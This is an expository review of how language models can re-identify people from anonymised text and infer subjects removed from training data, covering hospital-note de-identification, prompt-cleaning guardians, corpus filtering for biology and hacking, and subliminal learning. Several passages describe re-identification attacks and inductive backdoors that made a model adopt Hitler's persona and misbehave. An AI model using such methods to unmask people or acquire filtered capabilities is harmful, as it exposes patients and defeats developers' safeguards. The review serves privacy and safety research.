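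Even a guardian that finds every identifier may leave enough context for a reader to fill the gaps. Charpentier and Lison (2025) tested this in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, using 127 of the European court judgments that Pilán and colleagues had marked up by hand. The reader, a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters, searched background documents for each masked detail and filled the gaps one at a time, so that earlier guesses could help with later ones.

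| Background documents | Gaps filled correctly without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, legal reports and articles about the cases | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| The original judgments | 48.7% | 57.2% |

Background knowledge mattered far more than reasoning, which helped mainly when the reader had good material. Neither row measures the share of people exposed, because one correct name can do more to identify an applicant than a dozen correct dates. The 57% score in the second row reflects the small reader's limits more than the quality of the masking, since anyone with the original judgment could fill every gap by comparing the two texts.

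### Are cleaned hospital notes safe?

Hospitals have a strong reason to want reliable cleaning. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), data agreements and hospital policies often forbid staff to send patient notes to the cloud services that run the strongest models. US law treats notes as de-identified once the hospital removes 18 listed types of detail. Two recent studies seem to reach different conclusions about how well this kind of removal works.

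In *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues used Philter, a standard de-identification tool, to clean 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They trained a small language model on most of the notes to predict six facts about each patient or note, such as sex, borough and type of insurance. For each remaining patient, they picked someone at random from the people in a patient database who matched the model's predictions. At the best setting they tried, this had a 0.34% chance of finding the right patient, 37 times the chance from always guessing the most common value for each fact.

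Cleaning did little to hide where patients lived. On a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 83 at identifying a patient's borough from the original notes and 78 from the cleaned ones. It scored 59 from the diagnosis alone, which hospitals could not remove without making the notes useless for research.

A success rate of 0.34% means one right answer in about 300, with no way to tell which. By the EDPB's reasoning about salaries, that would hardly count as an effective attack. Jiang and colleagues extrapolate from their result that more than 800,000 city dwellers are exposed, but their attack ends with a random pick from everyone who matches. A database of the whole urban population would contain far more matches, so a random pick would be right less often. However, the model that read the notes was very weak, with only 110 million parameters. It reduced each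 note to six coarse facts, leaving out any rare illness or unusual accident that might have pointed to one person.

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran 13 detectors on 400 German discharge letters. A guardian that replaced everything flagged by any detector would have missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. In a newsletter post of the same name, Maier (2026) concluded that "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

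That conclusion holds for names, with some reservations. The letters had already been anonymised once, and the team inserted the names for the test, so the names may have been easier to find than those in a doctor's own notes. About one letter in ten still contained another kind of identifier, and the method deliberately left dates unchanged. The detectors also altered a moderate share of the other words, about 13%.

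Maier and colleagues also tried to match different letters about the same patient, using the words around each name. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on the cleaned letters, but only 2.7% of the time on the originals. They concede that these low figures "describe the corpus more than the protection". Emails from the energy company Enron provide better evidence, because the attack worked well on the originals. It identified the right person for 72% of the original emails and 0.9% of the cleaned ones, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on examples. But the detectors also altered 38% of the other words.

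The two studies are compatible. Maier and colleagues show that a guardian can find almost every name, and Jiang and colleagues show that the remaining text still carries some information about who the patient is. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives a worst-case example from childhood cancer, where the name of a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date may together identify one child. Neither Maier's team nor Jiang's gave cleaned notes to a leading model with web access, so their studies don't show how often such a model could name a patient.

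A detector may also work less well on a hospital's notes than it did elsewhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* cites a trained detector that found 39% of the names in one set of nursing notes, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. This supports Maier's recommendation to use several detectors at once.

### Models that consider what a text implies

Unlike the American list of 18 types, European law takes the reader into account. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers any information about an "identifiable natural person", and under its Recital 26, deciding whether someone is identifiable means considering "all means reasonably likely to be used". The UK regulator makes that phrase concrete with its motivated intruder test, which is based on an imagined competent investigator who can use the internet, public records and AI tools. Under this standard,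 an anonymous text can become personal data as investigations get cheaper.

Grötzner and Tippe wrote the test into instructions for a language model. The model reads a prompt and estimates how many people or organisations in the world fit its description. If it thinks there are fewer than five, it has to change the text, using the mildest method that works:

1. Delete sensitive details that the request does not need.
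2. Replace a name or code with a consistent invented one.
3. Replace a specific detail with a general one, such as "a leading UK university" for Oxford.
4. Mask the detail if nothing else is enough.

The instructions also cover trade secrets. The model has to check the whole prompt at once because a generic project name may be sensitive only when it appears with a company name, as Grötzner and Tippe explain. The table shows the share of risks that each guardian removed from 127 test prompts.

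| Kind of information | Presidio | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identifiers that stand alone | 52.6% | 100% |
| Trade secrets that stand alone | 28.8% | 97.6% |
| Trade secrets that depend on context | 3.1% | 89.9% |

A risk counted as removed when the raters, Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and a human expert, no longer saw it. A second expert reviewed their disagreements. The human check matters because a model is likely to overlook the same clues as a rater that it overlooked as a guardian. But in the test, nobody tried to identify anyone from the cleaned prompts, and the model relied on memory, without a search, to estimate how many people fit.

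This kind of scoring can count a replacement as a success even when it reveals more than the original. In one case, Gemini inferred from references to Tor and I2P, two networks for anonymous browsing, that a project called "OnionAnatomy" analysed media files from the darknet. It renamed the project "DarknetMediaAnalysis", which states what readers would have had to infer from the original name.

#### The missing local guardian

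Gemini 2.5 Pro runs on Google's servers, so using it sends the original prompt to the cloud. Grötzner and Tippe used it to stand in for a future local model because the small models they tried could not do the task. They tested three of Google's Gemma models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on a consumer graphics card. When context revealed especially sensitive facts, such as someone's health, the models' labels had an agreement score of about zero, the level expected by chance.

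Grötzner and Tippe conclude from this that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters lack the necessary reasoning. Three models from one family, chosen in mid-2025 and not trained for the task, are weak evidence for a general threshold. Models of about 8 billion parameters did much better at hiding traits in forum comments after training for that task, and Grötzner and Tippe expect that training a small model on Gemini's reasoning would help. Their main result therefore shows what a guardian about as capable as the reader could do, but not what a weaker one could do.

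The paper's abstract also says that protection rises with the length of the model's reasoning, with a correlation of 0.985. In the results, that figure is the correlation between the length of the reasoning and the time the model took, which would be expected to rise together. Gemini wrote about twice as much reasoning for the 27 prompts designed to be difficult, but it protected personal data less well in those prompts than in the others. Longer reasoning may still improve protection on a given prompt, just as it helped readers identify people, but this study did not test that.

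### When the answer depends on the secret

Grötzner and Tippe argue that in some technical prompts, privacy and usefulness are incompatible. In their example, a user cannot activate a program called PhotoMaster Pro X and quotes the error code ACT_005. Gemini changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" to protect confidential information. The code means nothing for any other program, so the cloud model could give only generic advice.

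This example only weakly supports the claim, because if thousands of people use the program, its name doesn't identify anyone and the guardian could have left it in. In a better example, from the prompts about careers, a researcher wanted advice that depended on a particular published paper and a niche topic, and Gemini left those details in. The paper lists its authors, so any version of the prompt specific enough to answer would probably also identify the researcher.

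Human reviewers compared the cloud model's answers to each original prompt and its cleaned version, and found that Gemini's cleaning ruined 18% of the answers and Presidio's 22%. Presidio did worst on the 27 difficult prompts, many of which told long personal stories, ruining 41% of the answers compared with Gemini's 15%. It also masked "Russians" and "Siberians" in a question about the Mongol invasions, which made the question unanswerable. Gemini did worse on 25 invented prompts full of names, codes and account details, ruining 28% compared with Presidio's 16%. Grötzner and Tippe suggest that a guardian should ask the user before removing a detail the answer may depend on, but the user would then have to judge what the detail reveals.

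### Placeholders as clues

A guardian that removes a name has to put something in its place. A placeholder such as "PERSON" shows the reader where a detail is missing and what kind it was. A realistic substitute, such as another name, reveals neither. Substitutes also help hide real names that the detector missed, because a missed name looks like another substitute but would stand out among placeholders.

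Maier and colleagues compared the two by giving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B a text with one name replaced and asking which of ten candidates it belonged to. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Texts | Correct with substitutes | Correct with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| News and other genres | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| Court judgments | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| Hospital letters | 8.5% | 12.0% |

The pattern suggests that the model was remembering texts from its training, since news articles are widely copied, the judgments are public and the hospital letters are restricted. The model can still recall a name hidden by a placeholder, but a false name steers it away from the real one. These results fit poorly with Maier's advice to spend money on finding more identifiers instead of on "cleverer replacement", because both columns come from replacing exactly the same words.

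The advantage of substitutes depends partly on the reader not knowing that the names are false. A reader who knows can replace every name with "PERSON" and get the placeholder version back. On the judgments, just telling the model about the substitution raised its success from 11.0% to 16.5%.

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a guardian of this kind for chatbots. It replaces personal details with invented ones of the same type, keeps the list of replacements on the user's computer, and puts the real details back into the chatbot's answer. In a test on 100 prompts, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was told that details had been replaced and asked to recover the originals. It recovered none of the 196 originals from the prompts with invented details, and three from versions that used placeholders instead. The difference between zero and three could easily be chance, and zero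 out of 196 is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 1.5%.

Jathanna argues that a stronger reader would do no better, because a randomly chosen substitute contains no information about the original. That is true of the substitute, but the reader also has the rest of the message. Two of the three details that Haiku recovered from the placeholder versions were places, which it must have inferred from context or guessed. If "Melbourne" becomes "Denver" but a complaint about hook turns remains, a capable reader has good reason to doubt that the city is Denver.

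Substitutes also have to be consistent, or the reader loses track of who is who. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports that few free tools keep substitutes both realistic and consistent across one patient's notes. Maier and colleagues found that 38% of people's substitutes in the Enron emails changed from one message to another, often because a name appeared in different forms in the original emails.

### Sending only what the task needs

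All these guardians start with a full prompt and remove things from it. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, for AI agents that run partly on the user's device. In its set-up, a small local model stores the user's profile and past tasks and passes difficult steps to a cloud model. To help each step succeed, the local model tends to send too much. To find a dentist, for example, it might include the user's exact address, insurance number and calendar.

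PRIVSCOPE checks each detail before a request leaves the device. It keeps account numbers and other direct identifiers on the device, drops anything else the step does not need, and sends the vaguest useful version of the rest, such as a neighbourhood instead of an address or a week instead of a date. If the cloud model returns a list of dentists, for example, the local model uses the private details to choose among them.

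In 100 medical booking tasks, this protection reduced the leakage of profile details from 17.7% to zero and an attacker's re-identification rate from 64.3% to 23.1%. With two of the three cloud models, the agent completed almost as many tasks as without it. The attacker's success rate varied only from 19.4% to 23.8% across the five local models Seeam and colleagues used.

That last result is encouraging for weak guardians, and a plausible explanation is that irrelevant details are easier to identify than revealing ones. Suppose the engineer at the flooded plant asks a cloud model how to dry out a motor. To remove revealing details, a guardian would have to infer that the ferry and the flood together identify the plant. If it instead keeps only what the task needs, it can leave out the ferry as irrelevant to the motor, without recognising it as a clue.

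The cleaned text still has to mention the flood, because the flood explains what happened to the motor, but this narrows the possible plants to those that flooded. Similarly, a request for a dentist reveals that someone needs one, which Seeam and colleagues do not count as a leak. Finding a provider is also unusually easy to divide between the cloud and the device, since the cloud model can search with a rough description and leave the choice to the device, whereas a lawyer who wants advice on a contract has to send most of it.

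A provider can also combine requests from the same account. One may mention a neighbourhood, another a week of absence and a third a medical specialty. Each may be vague enough by itself that a guardian checking one request at a time lets all three through.

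## Training data from which a subject has been removed

A company may want to keep a language model from learning about a subject, such as biological weapons. Before training, it uses a filter to delete documents on that subject from the corpus. The filter is the guardian, the remaining corpus is the release, and the model that trains on it is the reader. A corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to use little compute on each one. It is often a list of keywords or a small classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. The question is whether the trained model can work out the missing subject from the documents that the filter kept.

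### Piecing together a hidden fact

Filters usually judge one document at a time, but the evidence for a fact may be spread across thousands. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether models combine such evidence during training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that is, trained the finished models further on new examples.

In one task, each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and "City 50337", which was Paris. No example included the name. A single distance from Sydney places the city somewhere on a circle about 19,000 km in circumference, and fixing one point usually takes three distances. After training, the researchers asked the model which city it was, with no examples in the prompt.

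| Task | What each training example contained | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | One distance or direction | Which city it is | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Coin flips | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models leaned towards the right one of two coins |
| Functions | One input and one output | The rule, such as x + 14 | GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple rules |
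| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values is odd or even | Each value, 0 or 1 | GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

The coin task shows why a filter that reads one document at a time can't help. The two coins landed heads 70% and 80% of the time, and telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a filter would have no reason to delete any single flip.

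The 56% for cities probably overstates how precisely GPT-3.5 had located them. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km, so the model could not copy a near neighbour. But the five hidden cities were all famous (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). A model that had learned only that a place was somewhere around northern France would probably guess Paris, whereas a village in the same area would have been much harder to name.

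GPT-3.5 also failed on more complicated rules, and results varied with the wording of the question. The training data consisted entirely of hints, 5,045 for each city, whereas hints in a real corpus are mixed with much unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together a dangerous subject this way.

#### Training compared with prompting

An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt did worse than the fine-tuned version on all five tasks and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the facts during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when asked.

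This comparison is poor evidence that models infer secrets better from training than from a prompt, because the researchers did not let the model reason step by step about the examples in its prompt. Finding a city from a few distances is ordinary geometry, and a model that can write out its working or run code would probably do much better. But inference during training is harder to monitor, since the model never writes the reasoning down.

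#### Stronger models

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were given. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples of the kind it had trained on, so its advantage seems to have been in drawing conclusions from the training examples. The two models may differ in more than size, and OpenAI has not disclosed how.

Later work found similar differences. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models first learned facts about invented chatbots and then saw examples of chatbot behaviour. GPT-4o inferred which chatbot had produced the examples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so.

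Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless details about an unnamed man, such as his favourite composer, Wagner. Like quasi-identifiers, the details pointed to Adolf Hitler only in combination. The model adopted Hitler's persona and began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A filter that searched for Hitler's name would have kept all 90 details.

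In another experiment by the same researchers, a model trained on outdated bird names answered as if it were living in the 19th century. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the effect was broad in GPT-4.1, much weaker in an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) and not significant in the small Qwen3-8B. A developer who had checked the bird names only with Qwen3-8B would therefore have missed the effect.

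### Deleting biology before training

The best evidence in favour of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on an ordinary corpus and some on a filtered one. The filter had two stages:

1. **Keywords.** Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the main corpus.
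2. **Classifier.** A small language model read the flagged documents and returned those it judged harmless.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document. A milder version used the classifier only for the final phase of training, and the classifier reduced the share of documents deleted there from about 9% to 5%. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

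To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this exam, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also scored each answer separately, so a model could not compare the options. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

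#### How long the ignorance lasted

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning the subject. Methods that try to make an already trained model forget a subject usually fail within several hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

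The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle. Making the exam and the related document collections cost more than $200,000, and actually dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

Supplying the information in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer with the abstract of a particular paper in front of them. Given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still understand and use them, so a filtered model with web search may not need to infer anything. The researchers point out that in such cases, the user could also search without the model.

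Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences prevented an attack that used both fine-tuning and abstracts.

#### Why this guardian did well

A guardian filtering a training corpus can delete far more than it needs to. The guardian of the safety memo could not, because deleting every remark about weather, travel and equipment would have left nothing to read. O'Brien's filter could delete one document in twelve without noticeably harming the model's other abilities, so it did not have to identify which of those documents would have helped a reader learn the removed subject.

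However, the study did not test whether a weaker model can hide information from a stronger one, because the model that supplied the keywords had ten times as many parameters as the one trained on the corpus. The trained model was also too weak to pose much of a threat. Even without filtering, it scored just over 50% on the original exam, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The exam mainly tested whether the models remembered facts, and a more capable model might have inferred some of those facts from the documents that remained.

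### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a corpus while keeping biology. They filtered the corpus with a 224-million-parameter classifier and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the remaining text. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens, which lets a filter remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the page.

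Deleting medical tokens from the training data reduced the largest model's performance on medical text as much as cutting its training computation by a factor of 7,000. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. Both factors increased with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token deletion only slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

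This is encouraging, because one might expect a larger model to make up for more of what is missing. But the factor of 7,000 compares each filtered model with unfiltered ones. Filtered models still became better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse as models grow. As in O'Brien's study, the small filter had learned from more capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which labelled documents for it. A developer could likewise use its best existing model to prepare the corpus for the next one.

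Small amounts of leftover data can matter too. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. If a filter removes 99% of the 500,000 documents on a dangerous subject in a corpus, the model still trains on 5,000, roughly the number of hints that GPT-3.5 had about each hidden city.

### Hacking skills that survived a filter

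In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want the release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It also trained a version without this filtering and gave both versions the same test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

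| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it behind a rival that people could already download. But the filtered version, which was the one released, kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's lead over K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, according to the Kimi blog, so that lead came from more than one change. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro therefore measures the filter's effect better.

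The two scores show that this filter had a limited effect on this test. They don't show how much a thorough filter could achieve, because Moonshot gave few details. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement contains no information about the training data that outsiders could use to explain the model's gains. Outsiders don't know what share of the security material the filter caught, so they can't tell how much of the remaining skill came from documents it missed.

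K3.1 Pro could also have inherited some of the skill from K3. Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training, as Maier describes, but K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned. The filtered models in O'Brien's experiment, by contrast, had never seen the deleted documents.

According to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), Moonshot believes that getting better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long tasks also makes a model better at hacking, even without specific training. This is plausible and consistent with the high score after filtering, but a filter that let some hacking material through would also explain the score.

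### Facts to observe and skills to derive

The results for biology and hacking differ partly because the two tests required different kinds of knowledge. Some facts have to be observed, such as which of a company's plants flooded in March or how a particular virus behaved in an experiment. If a corpus contains no trace of such a fact, even an extremely capable model can only guess. Other knowledge can be derived from general principles, so a model that had learned enough geometry could prove Pythagoras' theorem even if a developer had deleted every mention of it.

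Filtering hides observed facts much better than skills a model can derive from other data. The biology exam largely tested experimental findings, and models that had not read about them scored near chance. In Moonshot's test, the model received the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts, so it had most of the facts it needed and had to use them to break into the program. That takes much the same skill as finding and fixing a bug, so a filter strict enough to remove the skill would probably have to remove a lot of ordinary programming. But the two studies used very different models and filters, so comparing them is not a controlled test of this distinction.

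Models trained only on old texts provide a cleaner test for observed facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well several such models predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Their predictions worsened around the date their training texts ended, and were worse overall for later events. Here a cutoff date takes the place of the guardian, and it works because texts written by 1913 could not report what happened in 1920.

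Even filtering by date can let later information into the corpus, for instance through a modern account of an old event. The developers of Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on texts from before 1930, avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that such tools can insert present-day facts into old documents. Telling a modern model to answer as if it lived in an earlier year is even less reliable, because its later knowledge still influences its answers.

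Hiding an observed fact also requires removing the indirect evidence for it. Deleting every statement that City 50337 is Paris does not hide the city's identity if the data still gives its distances from other cities. A developer can delete broadly around a subject to catch such evidence, but still has to guess how far it extends.

Many dangerous tasks require both knowledge that can be deduced and knowledge that can't. If a procedure depends on an experimental result that nobody could deduce, hiding that result may block the procedure, even for a model that could derive every other step. For a task such as hacking, where the user can supply the missing facts, there is much less for a filter to hide.

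### Behaviour passed on through unrelated data

Filtering is also less reliable against habits of behaviour than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on a corpus filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude without having learned any particular fact.

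A habit can even pass from one model to another through data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how students sometimes picked up the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open-weight models.

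A filter that looks for mentions of cats would not delete those numbers, and a human reader would find nothing about cats in them. But Cloud and colleagues found that the student generally learned from the numbers only if it had started from the same trained parameters as the teacher. The student's advantage over other readers was therefore its similarity to the teacher, and a far more capable model from a different family would probably learn nothing about cats from the same list.

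The effect may also depend on how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the danger is greatest for developers who use LoRA to fine-tune a model on text from another version of the same model. They could avoid it by generating the text with a model from a different family, without having to find the pattern in the numbers that carries the trait.

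## What a weaker model's failure to infer a secret shows

A developer who filters a training corpus cannot test it on future models, and a hospital's rules may forbid staff to show patient notes to the strongest existing ones. Both have to test with a weaker model, and they may take its failure to infer a secret as a sign that the text is safe to release.

The argument against doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

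1. The guardian approves a release when its own test reader cannot infer the secret.
2. A stronger reader can use clues that the test reader cannot.
3. The guardian's approval therefore puts no limit on what the stronger reader can learn.

The first premise describes how adversarial anonymisation and most similar methods work. The second is often true, though it depends on the two readers. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, named ten times as many peer reviewers as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The conclusion does not mean that approved releases usually leak. The test reader's failure is still some evidence that a release is safe, and how strong that evidence is depends on how much the two readers' abilities overlap.

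### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that depends on who is reading. Let X be the release, Y the secret and V the set of prediction methods available to a reader. Each method takes a release and gives a probability for every possible value of the secret. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. A method that gave the truth a probability of 100% pays nothing, one that gave it 50% pays 1 bit, and one that gave it 25% pays 2 bits. Then

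H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve with the release

H_V(Y) = the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve without it

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity is the usable information. In the safety memo example, the guardian's methods reduce the uncertainty about the plant from 5.3 bits to 1.6, so the memo gives the guardian 3.7 usable bits. A colleague who knows about the flood gets all 5.3 bits from the same memo.

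Suppose a stronger reader has a larger set of methods, U, that contains everything in V. The best method in V is also in U, so the lowest penalty achievable with U is the same or lower, that is, H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X). A guardian who knows only H_V(Y|X) cannot tell how much lower H_U(Y|X) is. The proof requires U to contain V, which is not guaranteed for two different language models but is true of any reader who can also run the guardian's model.

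A reader with more methods is sure to gain at least as much usable information only if a further condition holds. Suppose 90% of the people in a dataset have health insurance, and a crude reader can only give probabilities of 1%, 50% or 99%. Without a release, its best choice is to give 99% for everyone, with an average penalty of 0.68 bits. A finer reader can give 90%, which lowers the penalty to 0.47 bits. If a release then states who is insured, the crude reader gains about 0.66 bits and the finer one 0.47. The finer reader predicts better both before and after the release, but gains less because it started with less uncertainty. If both readers can give the base rate of 90%, as ordinary neural classifiers can, they start with the same penalty, and the reader with more methods gains at least as much.

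When V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure. For a realistic reader, the two can differ enormously. Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted message contains full information about the original for someone with unlimited computing power, and almost none for anyone else. A laptop can therefore hide a message from a supercomputer, so a weaker guardian can sometimes hide something from a stronger model. But encryption hides the message from everyone without the key, and a release is supposed to be readable.

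Encryption also shows that computation can create usable information, since anyone can read a message once somebody has decrypted it. No later processing can weaken a differential privacy guarantee, but a release that passed a test with a weak reader may fail it once another model has summarised the release and looked up the details.

Testing on more texts can show a guardian more precisely what its own kind of reader could learn, but not what a better reader could learn. Xu and colleagues proved that a guardian can estimate usable information from examples, with an error that typically halves when the number of examples quadruples. The estimate applies only to the set of methods the guardian chose.

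### A test on 1,000 texts

Suppose a guardian plans to release 1,000 texts, each containing one secret. A strong reader could infer 400 of the secrets. The guardian tests the texts with a weak reader, which infers 250 secrets, including 240 of those 400.

| | Strong reader succeeds | Strong reader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader succeeds | 240 | 10 | 250 |
| Weak reader fails | 160 | 590 | 750 |
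| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The guardian repairs the 250 texts so that nobody can infer anything from them. It tests all 1,000 again, and the weak reader finds nothing. The strong reader can still infer 160 secrets from the 750 texts that the guardian did not change.

The test led the guardian to prevent 240 of the 400 exposures. When the weak reader fails on a text, the strong reader's chance of success also falls from 40% to 21% (160 in 750). The weak reader's failure therefore cuts the risk by about half in this example, but the guardian's own results suggest that the risk is gone. By a common statistical rule, no successes in 750 attempts means that the true rate is probably below 0.4%. That limit is sound for the weak reader, but the strong reader's rate is more than 50 times higher.

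The number of secrets the guardian misses depends on the two readers' scores and on how many secrets both readers inferred. If all 250 of the weak reader's successes had been among the strong reader's 400, the guardian would have missed 150. That is the difference between the two scores, and the guardian can never miss fewer. If the two readers' successes had been unrelated, they would have shared about 100, and the guardian would have missed 300.

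#### Adding more test readers

A guardian could add a second weak reader in the hope of catching some of the 160. This helps only if the second reader succeeds on different texts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how often models make the same mistakes. In its simplest form, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

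In the example, the two readers agree (both succeed or both fail) on 830 of the 1,000 texts, or 83%. If their successes were unrelated, two readers with the same scores would agree on 55%. The similarity is therefore (0.83 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Across 130 models answering difficult multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the same is true of inferring secrets, a panel of good models will catch less than its size suggests, because its members will tend to miss the same clues. This similarity would help the guardian in one respect, since a test reader that misses the same clues as the eventual reader accurately predicts what that reader will infer. But the study compared models of roughly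 equal accuracy, so it does not show whether a much stronger reader misses the same clues as a weak one.

Goel and colleagues also found that models grade similar models leniently. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. This is a reason for caution when a guardian uses the same model to rewrite a text and to judge whether the rewrite is safe, although the study did not test hiding information.

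### Rewriting until the test reader fails

The example assumed perfect repairs. In practice, a guardian usually runs the adversarial loop until the test reader fails. This selects rewrites that defeat that particular reader, and some of them will leave the clue in place.

Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of removing the clue and a 20% chance of disguising it, so that the strong reader can still use it but the weak one can't. The other 50% of the time, the clue stays obvious and the guardian tries again. Every text eventually passes, but two in five still contain a disguised clue. Of the 240 texts that both readers could originally exploit, 96 would therefore still leak to the strong reader. With the 160 that the weak reader never flagged, a total of 256 texts would leak without the guardian's test detecting any of them.

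The rewriting is still worthwhile, since 256 is much better than 400. But passing the test is now weaker evidence that a text is safe from the strong reader, which can exploit 21% of the texts that passed at the first attempt and nearly 40% of those that passed after rewriting. A guardian that tries to preserve meaning may make this worse, because disguising a clue often changes the text less than removing it. A version of *GRASP* learned to disguise clues when its training penalised only the test reader's correct guesses.

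A model can infer a secret that an equally capable model missed. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small neural network to convert tweets into lists of numbers that would help predict a tweet's mood but not the writer's race. During training, a second network tried to predict race from the numbers, and the first was trained to make it fail. By the end, the second network was right 49.0% of the time, when random guessing would score 50%. The researchers then trained a new network of the same design to predict race from the finished numbers. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in training.

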